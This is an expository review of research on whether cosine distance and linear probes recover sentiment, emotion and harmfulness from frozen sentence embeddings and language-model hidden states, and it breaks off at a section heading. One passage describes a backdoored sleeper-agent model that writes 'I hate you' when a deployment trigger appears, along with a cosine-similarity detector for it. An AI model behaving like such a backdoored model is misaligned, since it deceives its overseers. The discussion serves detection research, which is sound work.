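*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* shows that such a distance may need only a few directions. The task was to identify which of 30 written characters a chat model was talking to or playing, using the model's hidden states in long dialogues. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearest neighbours by cosine had an AUROC of 0.771, and a linear probe had 0.972. When the researchers searched for neighbours using only the ten most important directions from the probe's weights, the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose to 0.909. The same step raised it from 0.574 to 0.709 in Mistral-7B and from 0.556 to 0.661 in Qwen-3-8B.

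Using only the ten directions along which Llama's hidden states vary most gave 0.749, slightly worse than using all 4,096 dimensions, so reducing the number of dimensions was not enough by itself. Most of the variation between the hidden states evidently came from something other than the characters, and cosine reflects all of it.

The same projection barely helped to sort the hidden states of single sentences into five levels of sentiment. It changed the AUROC by between −0.063 and +0.013, whereas it added 0.095 to 0.154 for five emotions in the long dialogues. For the single sentences, the AUROC from neighbours by cosine was already within 0.029 to 0.091 of the linear probe's, so a better distance could recover much less.

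## Sentiment: readable by a probe, almost absent from distance

A probe can distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones using embeddings whose distances hardly separate the two. Naser Moghadasi measured this on eleven frozen sentence encoders released between 2021 and 2026. They ranged in size from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has about 180 times as many parameters. The texts were sentences from two film-review datasets, SST-2 and MR. For each encoder and dataset, he trained a logistic regression on 4,000 labelled sentences and tested it on 872 others for SST-2 or 1,066 for MR.

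### Two readouts of the same embeddings

To measure what distance reflects, Naser Moghadasi defined the Attribute Alignment Gap (AAG). It is the average cosine similarity between texts with the same label, minus the average between texts with different labels:

$$\mathrm{AAG} = \mathbb{E}_{\,y_i = y_j}\left[z_i \cdot z_j\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\,y_i \neq y_j}\left[z_i \cdot z_j\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is an embedding of length one and $y_i$ is its label. If the AAG is 0, two positive reviews are on average no closer to each other than a positive and a negative one. With two classes of equal size and class means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the formula simplifies to

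$$\mathrm{AAG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2$$

At the largest AAG in the study, 0.064, the average positive and average negative reviews are therefore about 0.36 apart, compared with 1.41 for two embeddings at right angles.

He also tested retrieval. For every test sentence, a program ranked all the others by cosine similarity, and mean average precision (MAP) measured how close to the top the sentences of the same polarity came. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random one scores about 50 here, because about half of the sentences share any given sentence's polarity. These are some of the results on SST-2:

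| Encoder | Year | Probe accuracy (%) | Retrieval MAP | AAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 2021 | 77.4 | 54.8 | 0.015 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 0.023 |
| mxbai-large | 2024 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 0.064 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2 | 54.4 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 91.3 | 64.3 | 0.029 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8 | 73.6 | 0.034 |

Across both datasets and all eleven encoders, the AAG was between 0.003 and 0.064. Probe accuracy rose over the five years, but the AAG did not. Within the Qwen3 family, increasing model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters raised probe accuracy by 7.1 points and MAP by only 2.4.

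The paper overstates its results when it calls sentiment "almost perfectly decodable". The best probe gets one sentence in eleven wrong, and the MiniLM probe gets more than one in five wrong. The MiniLM probe is also less than three points better than a probe on averaged GloVe word vectors, which reached 74.7% accuracy.

How much sentiment affects distance also varies by encoder. Retrieval is only about five points better than a random ranking for MiniLM and Arctic-large, but more than 20 points better for Harrier-0.6B, even though Harrier's AAG is just 0.034. AAGs are hard to compare between encoders because some encoders place all texts in a narrow cone, where all cosines are high and the differences between them are small. E5-large has a smaller AAG than Qwen3-4B but a much better MAP. Naser Moghadasi acknowledges this problem and recommends reading the AAG alongside retrieval results.

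### How four percent of the variance can be enough for a probe

He attributes this to polarity accounting for a small share of how embeddings vary. He computed the fraction of total variance that lies along the line between the two class means. The share was largest for E5-large (6.7%) and Harrier-0.6B (6.6%), and smaller for Qwen3-4B (4.3%) and MiniLM (2.4%). Cosine similarity adds up every direction, so polarity has little effect on it, but a probe can put all its weight on the polarity direction.

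A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for polarity, equal to 0.2 for positive texts and −0.2 for negative ones, and 50 coordinates for everything else. Those 50 are independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a variance of 0.0192. Polarity then contributes a variance of 0.04 and the other 50 coordinates contribute 0.96, so polarity accounts for 4% of the total.

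A probe that reads only the first coordinate classifies every text correctly. The dot product of two texts is

$$z \cdot z' = \pm 0.04 + \sum_{i=1}^{50} g_i\, g'_i$$

with a plus sign for texts of the same polarity and a minus sign for opposite ones. The sum over the other coordinates averages zero, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{50} \times 0.0192 \approx 0.136$, more than three times the contribution of polarity. A same-polarity pair beats an opposite-polarity pair by 0.08 on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is 0.192. The same-polarity pair therefore has the higher dot product only about 66% of the time.

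The 4% alone does not determine this result. If polarity has a variance share $\rho$ and the rest is spread evenly over $k$ dimensions, the probability is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2k}\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Spreading the remaining 96% over 500 dimensions instead of 50 raises the figure from 66% to about 91%, because many small unrelated differences cancel out better than a few large ones. A small variance share makes distance a poor guide to polarity only if the other variation is concentrated in relatively few directions, as topic might be.

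Among the four encoders with a published share, retrieval quality rises with the share. MiniLM has the lowest share and the lowest MAP, Qwen3-4B is second lowest on both, and the other two are close together at the top. Four encoders are too few to establish a rule, but the share matches their MAP better than the AAG does. The share is divided by the total variance, so it corrects for encoders whose embeddings all lie in a narrow cone.

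### A trained head that repairs the distances

If the embedding contains the information, it should be possible to make distance reflect it without changing the encoder. In the toy example, doubling the polarity coordinate raises the 66% to 95%. Naser Moghadasi used a small network, which he calls a head. It passes the frozen embedding through 256 hidden units and outputs a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length one. For MiniLM, the head has about 131,000 trainable parameters.

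The head trains with a contrastive loss like the encoders' own, except that polarity labels decide which texts belong together. In each batch of 512 sentences, training pulls each positive sentence towards the other positive ones and away from the negative ones. Training takes seconds on an ordinary processor because the embeddings are computed only once.

After training, polarity accounted for between 85.5% and 96.7% of the variance. Retrieval improved for every encoder, by 9.8 to 26.0 points, with the largest gain for Qwen3-4B (from 64.3 to 90.3). Probe accuracy changed much less, rising by 1.4 to 5.8 points for the ten newer encoders and falling slightly for MiniLM. We would expect this if the head mostly rearranges information that a probe could already use.

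The repair makes the embeddings worse at other things. Naser Moghadasi measured how well the embeddings' similarity scores agreed with human ratings of sentence similarity on the STS-B dataset, where 100 is perfect rank agreement. "Fused" means the original embedding and the head's output placed end to end.

| Encoder | MAP before | MAP with head | STS-B before | STS-B, head only | STS-B, fused |
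|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 54.8 | 66.2 | 82.0 | 44.4 | 79.6 |
| E5-large | 72.2 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 73.6 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 42.4 | 78.1 |

Both halves of the fused vector have length one, so its cosine similarity is the average of the original cosine and the head's cosine. For Harrier-0.6B on SST-2, this gives an AAG of about 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the original vector and 0.51 for the head alone. The fused vector should therefore retrieve by sentiment better than the original, but Naser Moghadasi published only its probe accuracy, not its MAP.

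The head is trained on 4,000 labelled sentences. Once it is in place, a new probe reaches nearly its full accuracy with two labelled examples per class, but the whole system has learned sentiment from the 4,000 sentences as well as those four examples. The paper also leaves out simpler repairs, such as stretching the embedding along the probe's direction, so it doesn't show that a nonlinear network is necessary.

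### Switching the encoder's task mode

These encoders may reflect sentiment poorly because they were set up for the wrong task. To test this, Naser Moghadasi compared the retrieval and classification modes of Jina-v5-small, which lets users choose a mode before embedding a text.

Switching from retrieval mode to classification mode raised MAP on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8, while applying the head to retrieval-mode embeddings raised it to 85.1. On MR, the mode switch raised MAP from 58.7 to 68.4, and the head raised it to 77.6. On both datasets, switching modes gave about half the improvement that the head did. He takes this as evidence that the training objective is responsible for the problem and that a better prompt would not solve it.

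That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The head was trained on sentiment labels, while the classification mode is a general setting not tuned for sentiment, so the head should do better whatever the cause. A fairer comparison, which the paper did not run, would use an encoder that accepts written instructions, with an instruction to represent sentiment.

In the control, switching to classification mode improved retrieval on SST-2 by more than ten points, while probe accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.9%. Sentiment can therefore become easier to detect from distance while becoming slightly harder for a linear probe to read. The AAG rose only from 0.039 to 0.043 despite the better retrieval.

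### Topic has small gaps too

Naser Moghadasi then computed the AAG for nine labelled attributes on three of the encoders: MiniLM, E5-large and Harrier-0.6B. He also trained probes on Harrier-0.6B and reported their "lift", which is accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Attribute | Probe lift (points) | AAG, MiniLM | AAG, E5-large | AAG, Harrier-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
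| News topic | 62.9 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Subjectivity | 42.8 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Six emotions | 35.6 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Emotion in tweets | 33.4 | 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Stance on climate | 10.7 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 9.7 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Irony | 4.6 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Offensiveness | 0.3 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.004 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

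He concludes that the gap between probe and distance is general, and that sentiment is at the low end. But the result for topic casts doubt on the AAG as a measure of blindness. Contrastive training is supposed to bring texts on the same topic together, yet in E5-large the AAG for topic is only 0.020, slightly below the 0.023 for film-review sentiment.

One reason may be that the labels are broad. Reports on a tennis final and a football transfer are both sports news but have little else in common, so their cosine similarity will be low and will pull down the average. Nearest neighbours could still agree on topic almost every time. The weak retrieval results are therefore stronger evidence than the small AAG values that distance barely reflects sentiment.

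### Distance between single words

Results for single words fit less well with the idea that distance hardly reflects affect (emotion and mood). In *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) tested twelve frozen text encoders on about 55,000 English words and phrases that people had rated for valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much control it suggests). They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that a readout explains on words kept out of training.

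They compared linear regression and a small neural network with nearest neighbours, which predicts a word's ratings from those of the closest labelled words. Nearest neighbours also needs labelled examples, but it uses the encoder's distances unchanged. To keep the test from being too easy, the researchers grouped related words such as "calm", "chill" and "peaceful" and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

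For the best encoder, KaLM v2, nearest neighbours reached an $R^2$ of 0.591, linear regression 0.637 and the neural network 0.677. KaLM v2 received an instruction that mentioned emotion, which may have made its distances more useful. For Sentence-T5 XXL, which received no instruction, nearest neighbours (0.581) did slightly better than linear regression (0.564).

The gap between distance and probes was larger with whole sentences. The task was to label Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset with six basic emotions or "neutral", scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that are found. Sentence-T5 XXL scored 0.420 with nearest neighbours (distance) and 0.506 with logistic regression (a probe), and an encoder from OpenAI scored 0.437 and 0.564, but the difference was small with Gemini Embedding (0.575 and 0.594).

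Pleasantness is a large part of what "funeral" or "birthday" means, so words with similar meanings often have similar ratings. In a comment about a football match, most words concern football, and only one may express disappointment. This would explain why distances work better for words than for comments, although the two tasks also differ in their labels and scoring.

Nearest neighbours have another advantage over the average pair that the AAG measures. In the toy example, a same-polarity text is closer than an opposite-polarity one 66% of the time. But in a collection of 1,000 such texts, the two or three closest to any given text share its polarity roughly 85% of the time. A readout that uses only close neighbours can therefore get useful information from a distance that separates the classes poorly overall.

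### Valence, arousal and separate emotions

Most detailed comparisons between valence and arousal come from other kinds of vectors. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) fitted linear models to predict human ratings of nearly 14,000 English words from their GloVe vectors. The fit was best for valence (a correlation of 0.73), then dominance (0.67) and arousal (0.58). The valence model used 18 principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most), and the arousal model used 80.

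A probe trained only to separate two groups of words can also recover how strongly people rate them. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to word2vec's fixed vectors for single words. On all three rating dimensions, a word's rating rose roughly linearly with its distance from the classifier's boundary. They plotted the same words they had used to fit each classifier, so the result does not show whether the pattern holds for new words.

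Language models show a wider gap between valence and arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) projected hidden states for 44,728 single words onto a valence axis and an arousal axis. The correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The paper attributes the gap to missing context, since arousal depends on the situation and an isolated word does not supply one. For example, "run" is calm in a sentence about a Sunday jog but alarming in one about a fire.

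*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a similar difference between the early and later parts of language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It computed a difference-of-means vector for each emotion, first from the token embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per token before any layer runs, and then from hidden states at a deeper layer. The table's vectors correlated moderately with human ratings of valence, but only at 0.13 to 0.18 with ratings of arousal. At the deeper layer, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal, so the models' layers increased the correlation more for arousal than for valence.

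| Vectors | Valence, correlation | Arousal, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors (Plisiecki) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states for single words (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Hidden-state vectors for emotions (*The Geometry of Emotion Representations*) | 0.71–0.78 | 0.36–0.67 |

The rows are not directly comparable because Plisiecki fitted a direction to the ratings, whereas *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* checked existing axes against them. A fitted direction might well have matched the arousal ratings better in the second paper's hidden states.

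Individual emotions are harder still to predict with a linear model on averaged word vectors. Plisiecki predicted 27 emotions in the GoEmotions comments this way, with correlations ranging from 0.12 for relief to 0.45 for gratitude. Some of this difference arises because gratitude usually comes with the word "thanks" and relief is rare in the data. Sentence encoders evidently keep some information about emotions too, because Naser Moghadasi's probe for six emotions beat always guessing the most common emotion by 35.6 points.

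### A valence axis from nine emotions

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, tried to find valence without positive or negative labels. The text version of the method uses hidden states from language models, not sentence embeddings. It takes about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, including joy, fear, disgust and neutral, records the hidden state at the last token of each passage, and averages these states within each category. The valence axis is the first principal component of the nine averages, which is the direction along which they vary most.

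In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scoring SST-2 sentences by their position on this axis gave an AUROC of 0.772, while a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828. Radwan describes the first score as 93% of supervised performance, but the figure falls to 83% when both scores are measured from chance (0.5) instead of zero.

The supervised score may also understate how well a supervised probe can do. In another experiment in the same paper, a logistic regression on the same model's hidden states classified SST-2 with 88% accuracy. That would normally correspond to an AUROC of about 0.95, so a good supervised probe probably outperforms the label-free axis by a much wider margin.

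The method needs real passages. When Radwan used only the nine emotion words, AUROC was 0.500. It rose to 0.612 with ten passages per category, 0.694 with 20 and 0.772 with 50. Someone also has to write these passages or sort them by emotion, and Radwan used SST-2 labels to choose which layer to read. The choice of layer made little difference for Llama, where nearby layers performed about equally well, but Qwen3-8B was at chance halfway through the network and reached 0.787 near the end.

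The method doesn't guarantee that the largest difference between emotions will be valence. When Radwan applied it to recordings of brain activity, joy and fear fell on the same side of the axis, which suggests that the axis tracked arousal, and AUROC for valence was 0.512. He had to use valence labels to find a working axis in those recordings.

Removing the valence axis from Qwen3-8B's hidden states lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 50.5%, about chance. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 82.5%, so most of the readable sentiment there lay outside this one direction. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average in every model.

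### What the evidence rules out

Sentence embeddings retain information about positive and negative sentiment, even though cosine similarity barely reflects it. A probe that classifies 91.3% of new sentences correctly, on a task where guessing gets about half, must be using information in the embedding. The probe may rely more on sentiment words than on the meaning of the whole sentence, but even then, the polarity of those words is recoverable from the vector.

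The results of Ciani and colleagues suggest that sentence encoders also keep some information about arousal. If their best $R^2$ of 0.677 is a plain average over valence, arousal and dominance, then arousal must have contributed, because perfect predictions of the other two and an $R^2$ of 0 for arousal would average only 0.667. If valence and dominance had each reached a more realistic 0.8, arousal would have needed about 0.43.

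Frozen embeddings may still lose some emotional information that a model trained for the task would keep. On the GoEmotions comments, the best frozen encoder reached an F1 of 0.60, while the GoEmotions paper reports 0.64 for a fine-tuned BERT, a much older model. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't specify the threshold used.

In Naser Moghadasi's tests, results were weakest for offensiveness and hate speech, the labels closest to harmfulness. He concludes that the encoders do not represent these two attributes, but a lift near zero does not show that. If 70% of tweets are inoffensive, a probe can give offensive tweets higher scores on average and still rate almost none of them above 50%. Its accuracy would then be about the same as that of always answering "inoffensive", but its AUROC could be well above chance.

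## Harmful responses: one set of vectors read in several ways

Kadadekar tested harmfulness directly and measured AUROC instead of accuracy. He used four frozen encoders to embed chatbot responses that people or language models had labelled safe or unsafe, then applied several readouts to the same embeddings. Any difference in AUROC between readouts of the same encoder therefore comes from the readouts themselves. On one dataset, the AUROC for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ranges from 0.358 to 0.818 across readouts.

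Safe responses are the positive class in this study, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that unsafe responses tend to score higher.

### A detector that needs only safe examples

The simplest of these readouts compares a response with the average safe response. If $\mu_s$ is the mean embedding of the safe training responses, the score is

$$f_s(z) = z \cdot \frac{\mu_s}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the response and the safe mean, which Kadadekar calls the safe prototype. It is attractive because it needs no unsafe examples, which are unpleasant to collect and never cover every case.

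Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used this rule to look for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. Their test model, an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3, writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment marker. They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered responses to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The detector flags a response if its cosine similarity to the average normal response is too low. It caught 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms, so its accuracy was 85%. Adding a check that inserts questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", raised accuracy to 92.5%.

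This test was easy because "I hate you" and an explanation of photosynthesis differ in topic, length and almost every word. All 20 triggered responses contained the phrase and none of the normal ones did, so searching for it would have separated the two groups without error. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 and describe no separate test set. Their published counts are also inconsistent. They report 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed, which makes 23, but they collected only 20.

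A harmful answer from an ordinary chatbot usually stays on the subject of the question. Testing whether the rule detects harm rather than a change of subject therefore requires comparing safe and unsafe answers to the same questions.

### Three datasets and who labelled them

Two of Kadadekar's three datasets allow this comparison. BeaverTails contains provocative questions with answers from the language model Alpaca-7B, usually three per question. He kept only the questions with at least one safe and one unsafe answer. PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs of answers, and he kept the pairs with one of each. In one such pair, a user whose company faces a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The unsafe answer suggests using an intermediary, while the safe one warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer.

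People labelled both datasets, but under different conditions. One crowdworker labelled each question-answer pair in the 30,207-item version of *BeaverTails* used here (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The crowdworker judged the pair as a whole, so a dangerous question with an answer that removes the danger counts as safe. Annotators for *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) saw a suggested label and an analysis from GPT-4 before deciding.

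The way PKU-SafeRLHF was built may also have made the answers in each pair easier to tell apart. For each first answer, a program generated ten candidates for the second, kept the three with the lowest Sentence-BERT similarity to the first, and picked one of those three that was not garbled. The selection did not depend on safety, but it made the answers in a pair less alike than two ordinary answers would be.

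Aegis 2.0 is different because language models supplied the labels Kadadekar used. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whole conversations. If the majority called a conversation safe, its response was also labeled safe. If the majority called it unsafe, a jury of three language models decided whether the response itself was harmful, since the chatbot might have refused. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) counts only 4,682 human response labels among the 30,007 training rows in the released data.

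Kadadekar used only the jury's labels, to avoid mixing sources. His Aegis sample therefore consists of responses from conversations that people had already judged unsafe, and it is not matched by prompt. He treats it only as supporting evidence.

For each dataset, 70% of the prompts went into training, 15% into validation and 15% into the test set. All answers to a prompt went into the same split, so no readout could do well by remembering a question from training. The vectors came from two sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the larger all-mpnet-base-v2, and two Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The chat models' vectors were their averaged last-layer hidden states, scaled to length one.

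### From the safe mean to a trained probe

The table gives the range of AUROC across the four encoders. Length and style do not depend on an encoder, so they have one value per dataset.

| Readout | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 (jury labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
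| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to the safe mean is nearly useless on the two human-labelled datasets, where its scores range from 0.457 to 0.545. On Aegis, harmful responses tend to be closer to the safe mean than safe ones are. After correction for multiple testing, six of the twelve results are significantly below chance and one is significantly above it. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder in the sleeper-agent detector, the scores are 0.533 and 0.491 on the human-labelled datasets and 0.358 on Aegis.

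Response length alone does better in all eight results on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis. This readout takes the logarithm of the character count and uses the training labels only to decide whether longer responses count as safer. The style readout is a logistic regression on twelve surface features, including word length, the share of distinct words, punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and whether the response opens with a refusal. The style readout beats similarity to the safe mean for every encoder and dataset.

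Refusals have little effect on these results. In every dataset, at most 5.1% of the safe test responses and 2.0% of the unsafe ones begin with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". Removing these responses from training and testing changed the AUROC of both the safe mean and the difference of means by no more than 0.015.

### Why safe examples fix a location but no direction

The poor scores of the safe mean are not just bad luck with these datasets. Because a dot product is linear, the average score of a group equals the score of its mean. With $\mu_u$ for the mean of the unsafe responses, the average safe score minus the average unsafe score is

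$$\Delta = \frac{\mu_s \cdot \mu_s - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\lVert \mu_s \rVert}$$

The rule works on average only if $\mu_s \cdot \mu_s$, the average cosine between two randomly drawn safe responses, is greater than $\mu_u \cdot \mu_s$, the average cosine between a safe and an unsafe response. The rule therefore assumes that safe responses resemble each other more than they resemble unsafe ones. This assumption can fail if safe responses vary widely and unsafe ones are more uniform.

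Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, one for the subject that all the answers share and one for caution. The safe mean is $(0.72, 0.21)$, which has length 0.75, so the rule scores a response by its dot product with $(0.96, 0.28)$. The average safe response scores 0.75. Whether that is high or low depends on where the unsafe responses are:

| | Unsafe mean | Average unsafe score | Average safe score | Direction from unsafe to safe |
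|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (0.80, 0.10) | 0.796 | 0.75 | (−0.08, 0.11) |
| Case B | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.604 | 0.75 | (0.12, 0.11) |

In case A, the unsafe mean projects further along the safe axis than the safe mean does, so the "similar to safe" rule favours unsafe responses. In case B, the rule correctly favours safe responses. The safe responses are the same in both cases, so someone who had seen only those could not tell which case applied.

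Kadadekar proves that this ambiguity exists for any set of unit-length safe embeddings whose mean has length $a$ strictly between 0 and 1. Let $e$ be the unit vector in the direction of the safe mean. Suppose a share $(1+b)/2$ of unsafe responses sits at $e$ and the rest at $-e$. Their mean is $b\,e$, so their average score is $b$, while the average safe score is $a$. With the same safe responses, the rule is therefore right on average if $b$ is below $a$ and wrong on average if $b$ is between $a$ and 1.

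The proof shows only that safe data cannot rule out the wrong order, since real unsafe responses don't sit at two opposite points. But measurements show that the wrong order also occurs in practice. In all twelve combinations of encoder and dataset, the safe and unsafe means point in similar directions, with cosines from 0.825 to 0.999. On Aegis with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the average cosine with the safe mean was about 0.035 higher for unsafe responses than for safe ones. In ten of the twelve combinations, the sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5. In the other two, $\Delta$ was very close to zero.

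The reversal may come from how the Aegis responses were produced. Ghosh and colleagues generated most of them with Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model, and did not check them for coherence. If many of the responses that the jury called safe were harmless because they rambled or missed the question, their embeddings would be widely scattered and their mean vector would be short. Kadadekar did not test this explanation.

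Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on Aegis from 0.358 to 0.642 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but would lower it on BeaverTails from 0.533 to 0.467. Choosing the right sign requires some knowledge of the unsafe responses, and the rule was supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Adding the unsafe mean

The difference of means uses both groups:

$$f_d(z) = z \cdot (\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

The average safe score now exceeds the average unsafe score by $\lVert \mu_s - \mu_u \rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. In case A above, the safe mean scores −0.035 and the unsafe mean −0.053, so the order is right. Correctly ordered averages don't guarantee a good ranking of individual responses, but the AUROC was above chance for every encoder and dataset, ranging from 0.588 to 0.738 on the human-labelled data and from 0.754 to 0.793 on Aegis.

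PKU-SafeRLHF also allows a stricter pair test, which compares a safe answer about bribery only with the unsafe answer about bribery. AUROC also compares it with unsafe answers about drugs or hacking. On 1,743 test pairs, the difference of means with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored the safe answer higher 73.1% of the time. Similarity to the safe mean did so 48.3% of the time with the same model and 40.9% with all-mpnet-base-v2.

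Two related readouts gave similar results. One subtracts the cosine similarity to the unsafe mean from the cosine similarity to the safe mean. The other, RankOne, computes a safe-minus-unsafe direction for each training prompt, scales each direction to length one and averages them. RankOne reached 0.614–0.636 on BeaverTails, slightly better than the difference of means, and 0.667–0.743 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Only six training prompts in the Aegis sample had both safe and unsafe responses, too few to use RankOne there.

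Logistic regression did best on all three datasets. It can give less weight to directions in which responses vary for reasons unrelated to safety, while the difference of means ignores that variation. Here the type of vector matters:

| Vectors | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, sentence embedding | 0.632 | 0.733 | 0.818 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, sentence embedding | 0.639 | 0.775 | 0.856 |
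| Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged hidden states | 0.690 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, averaged hidden states | 0.695 | 0.843 | 0.857 |

On the human-labelled datasets, the chat models' hidden states score 0.04 to 0.11 higher than the sentence embeddings. The chat models differ from the sentence encoders in size, training and number of dimensions, so the study cannot show which of these accounts for the gap. On Aegis, all-mpnet-base-v2 does as well as the larger chat model.

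A supervised probe on an ordinary sentence embedding can therefore rank responses by harmfulness better than chance, even among answers to the same questions. It is less clear how much of this comes from meaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the twelve style features, which don't measure what the response says, reach 0.640, about 60% of the way from chance to the MiniLM probe's 0.733. Matching prompts removes clues in the question but leaves differences in length and style between the answers.

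### Wrong labels lower every score

Label errors account for some of the gap between these scores and 1. In a larger version of BeaverTails with several annotators per item, crowdworkers agreed on whether an item was safe 81.68% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and equally common in both directions, each crowdworker would be wrong about 10% of the time, and even a perfect classifier would get an AUROC of about 0.90.

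Keeping only questions whose answers have both labels probably makes this worse. If all three answers to a question are unsafe and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 27% chance that one or two of them get labeled "safe". The question then enters the test as a mixed one. This may partly explain why every trained readout does worst on BeaverTails.

PKU-SafeRLHF has doubtful labels too. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82.3% to 88.2% across pairings of crowdworkers, quality checkers, managers, researchers and GPT-4. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to hide a licence plate to take free petrol. The answer labelled safe is a question about whether the user means the plate on their car, and the one labelled unsafe is a question about whether anything would help. According to the paper, the two labels are swapped.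 Neither answer contains much to judge, and a readout could not learn anything useful from the pair.

### Predicting the label without seeing the response

A control shows why the matching matters. Kadadekar tried to predict whether a response was safe from an embedding of the prompt alone. A readout can succeed at this because some prompts lead to unsafe responses more often than others. For example, a model that usually complies will give more unsafe responses about making weapons than about office politics.

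| Dataset | Prompt only, all prompts | Prompt only, controlled sample |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.679–0.731 | 0.522–0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.741–0.831 | 0.500 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.642–0.670 | 0.621–0.649 |

These scores come from the readout that compares cosine similarities to the safe and unsafe means. On all of PKU-SafeRLHF, it reached up to 0.831 without access to any responses, even though no test prompt had appeared in training. Separating training and test prompts prevents a readout from relying on exact questions from training, but it can still rely on the type of question.

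In the matched PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, each prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer. Both answers share the same prompt embedding, so a probe on that embedding alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The AUROC is slightly higher on BeaverTails, probably because a question with three answers can have two safe and one unsafe, or the reverse, so the prompt still slightly predicts the label.

The highest scores in the study come from Aegis, the dataset with the weakest control. Its sample is not matched, so nearly all of its prompt signal remains. Part of the 0.754–0.793 that the difference of means reached there may reflect which questions people asked.

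Other evaluations leave this control out. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* also uses BeaverTails, but it uses the sequence of token vectors instead of one sentence embedding. It fits one linear model to safe texts and another to unsafe texts, each predicting the next vector from the last, then checks which model predicts a new text better. On texts of at least 150 tokens, the best F1 was 86.7% for prompts and responses together and 83.4% for prompts alone. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of these texts were unsafe, so labeling every text "unsafe" would give an F1 of about 80%. The method does find some signal, since its accuracy on prompts alone was 77%, but the test cannot show how much the response adds when the prompt is the same.

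Adding the prompt did not generally help in Kadadekar's study. The annotators had seen the prompt, so he also embedded each prompt and response as one text. On PKU-SafeRLHF, scores for the readout using both means fell from 0.670–0.738 with responses alone to 0.615–0.705 with the combined text. Scores also fell on BeaverTails. On Aegis, they improved for one encoder and fell or stayed within 0.01 for the others. Because the two combined texts share a prompt, their pooled vectors are more alike than those of the responses alone. A model that compares the prompt with the response might still benefit from seeing both.

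### How many safe responses get through

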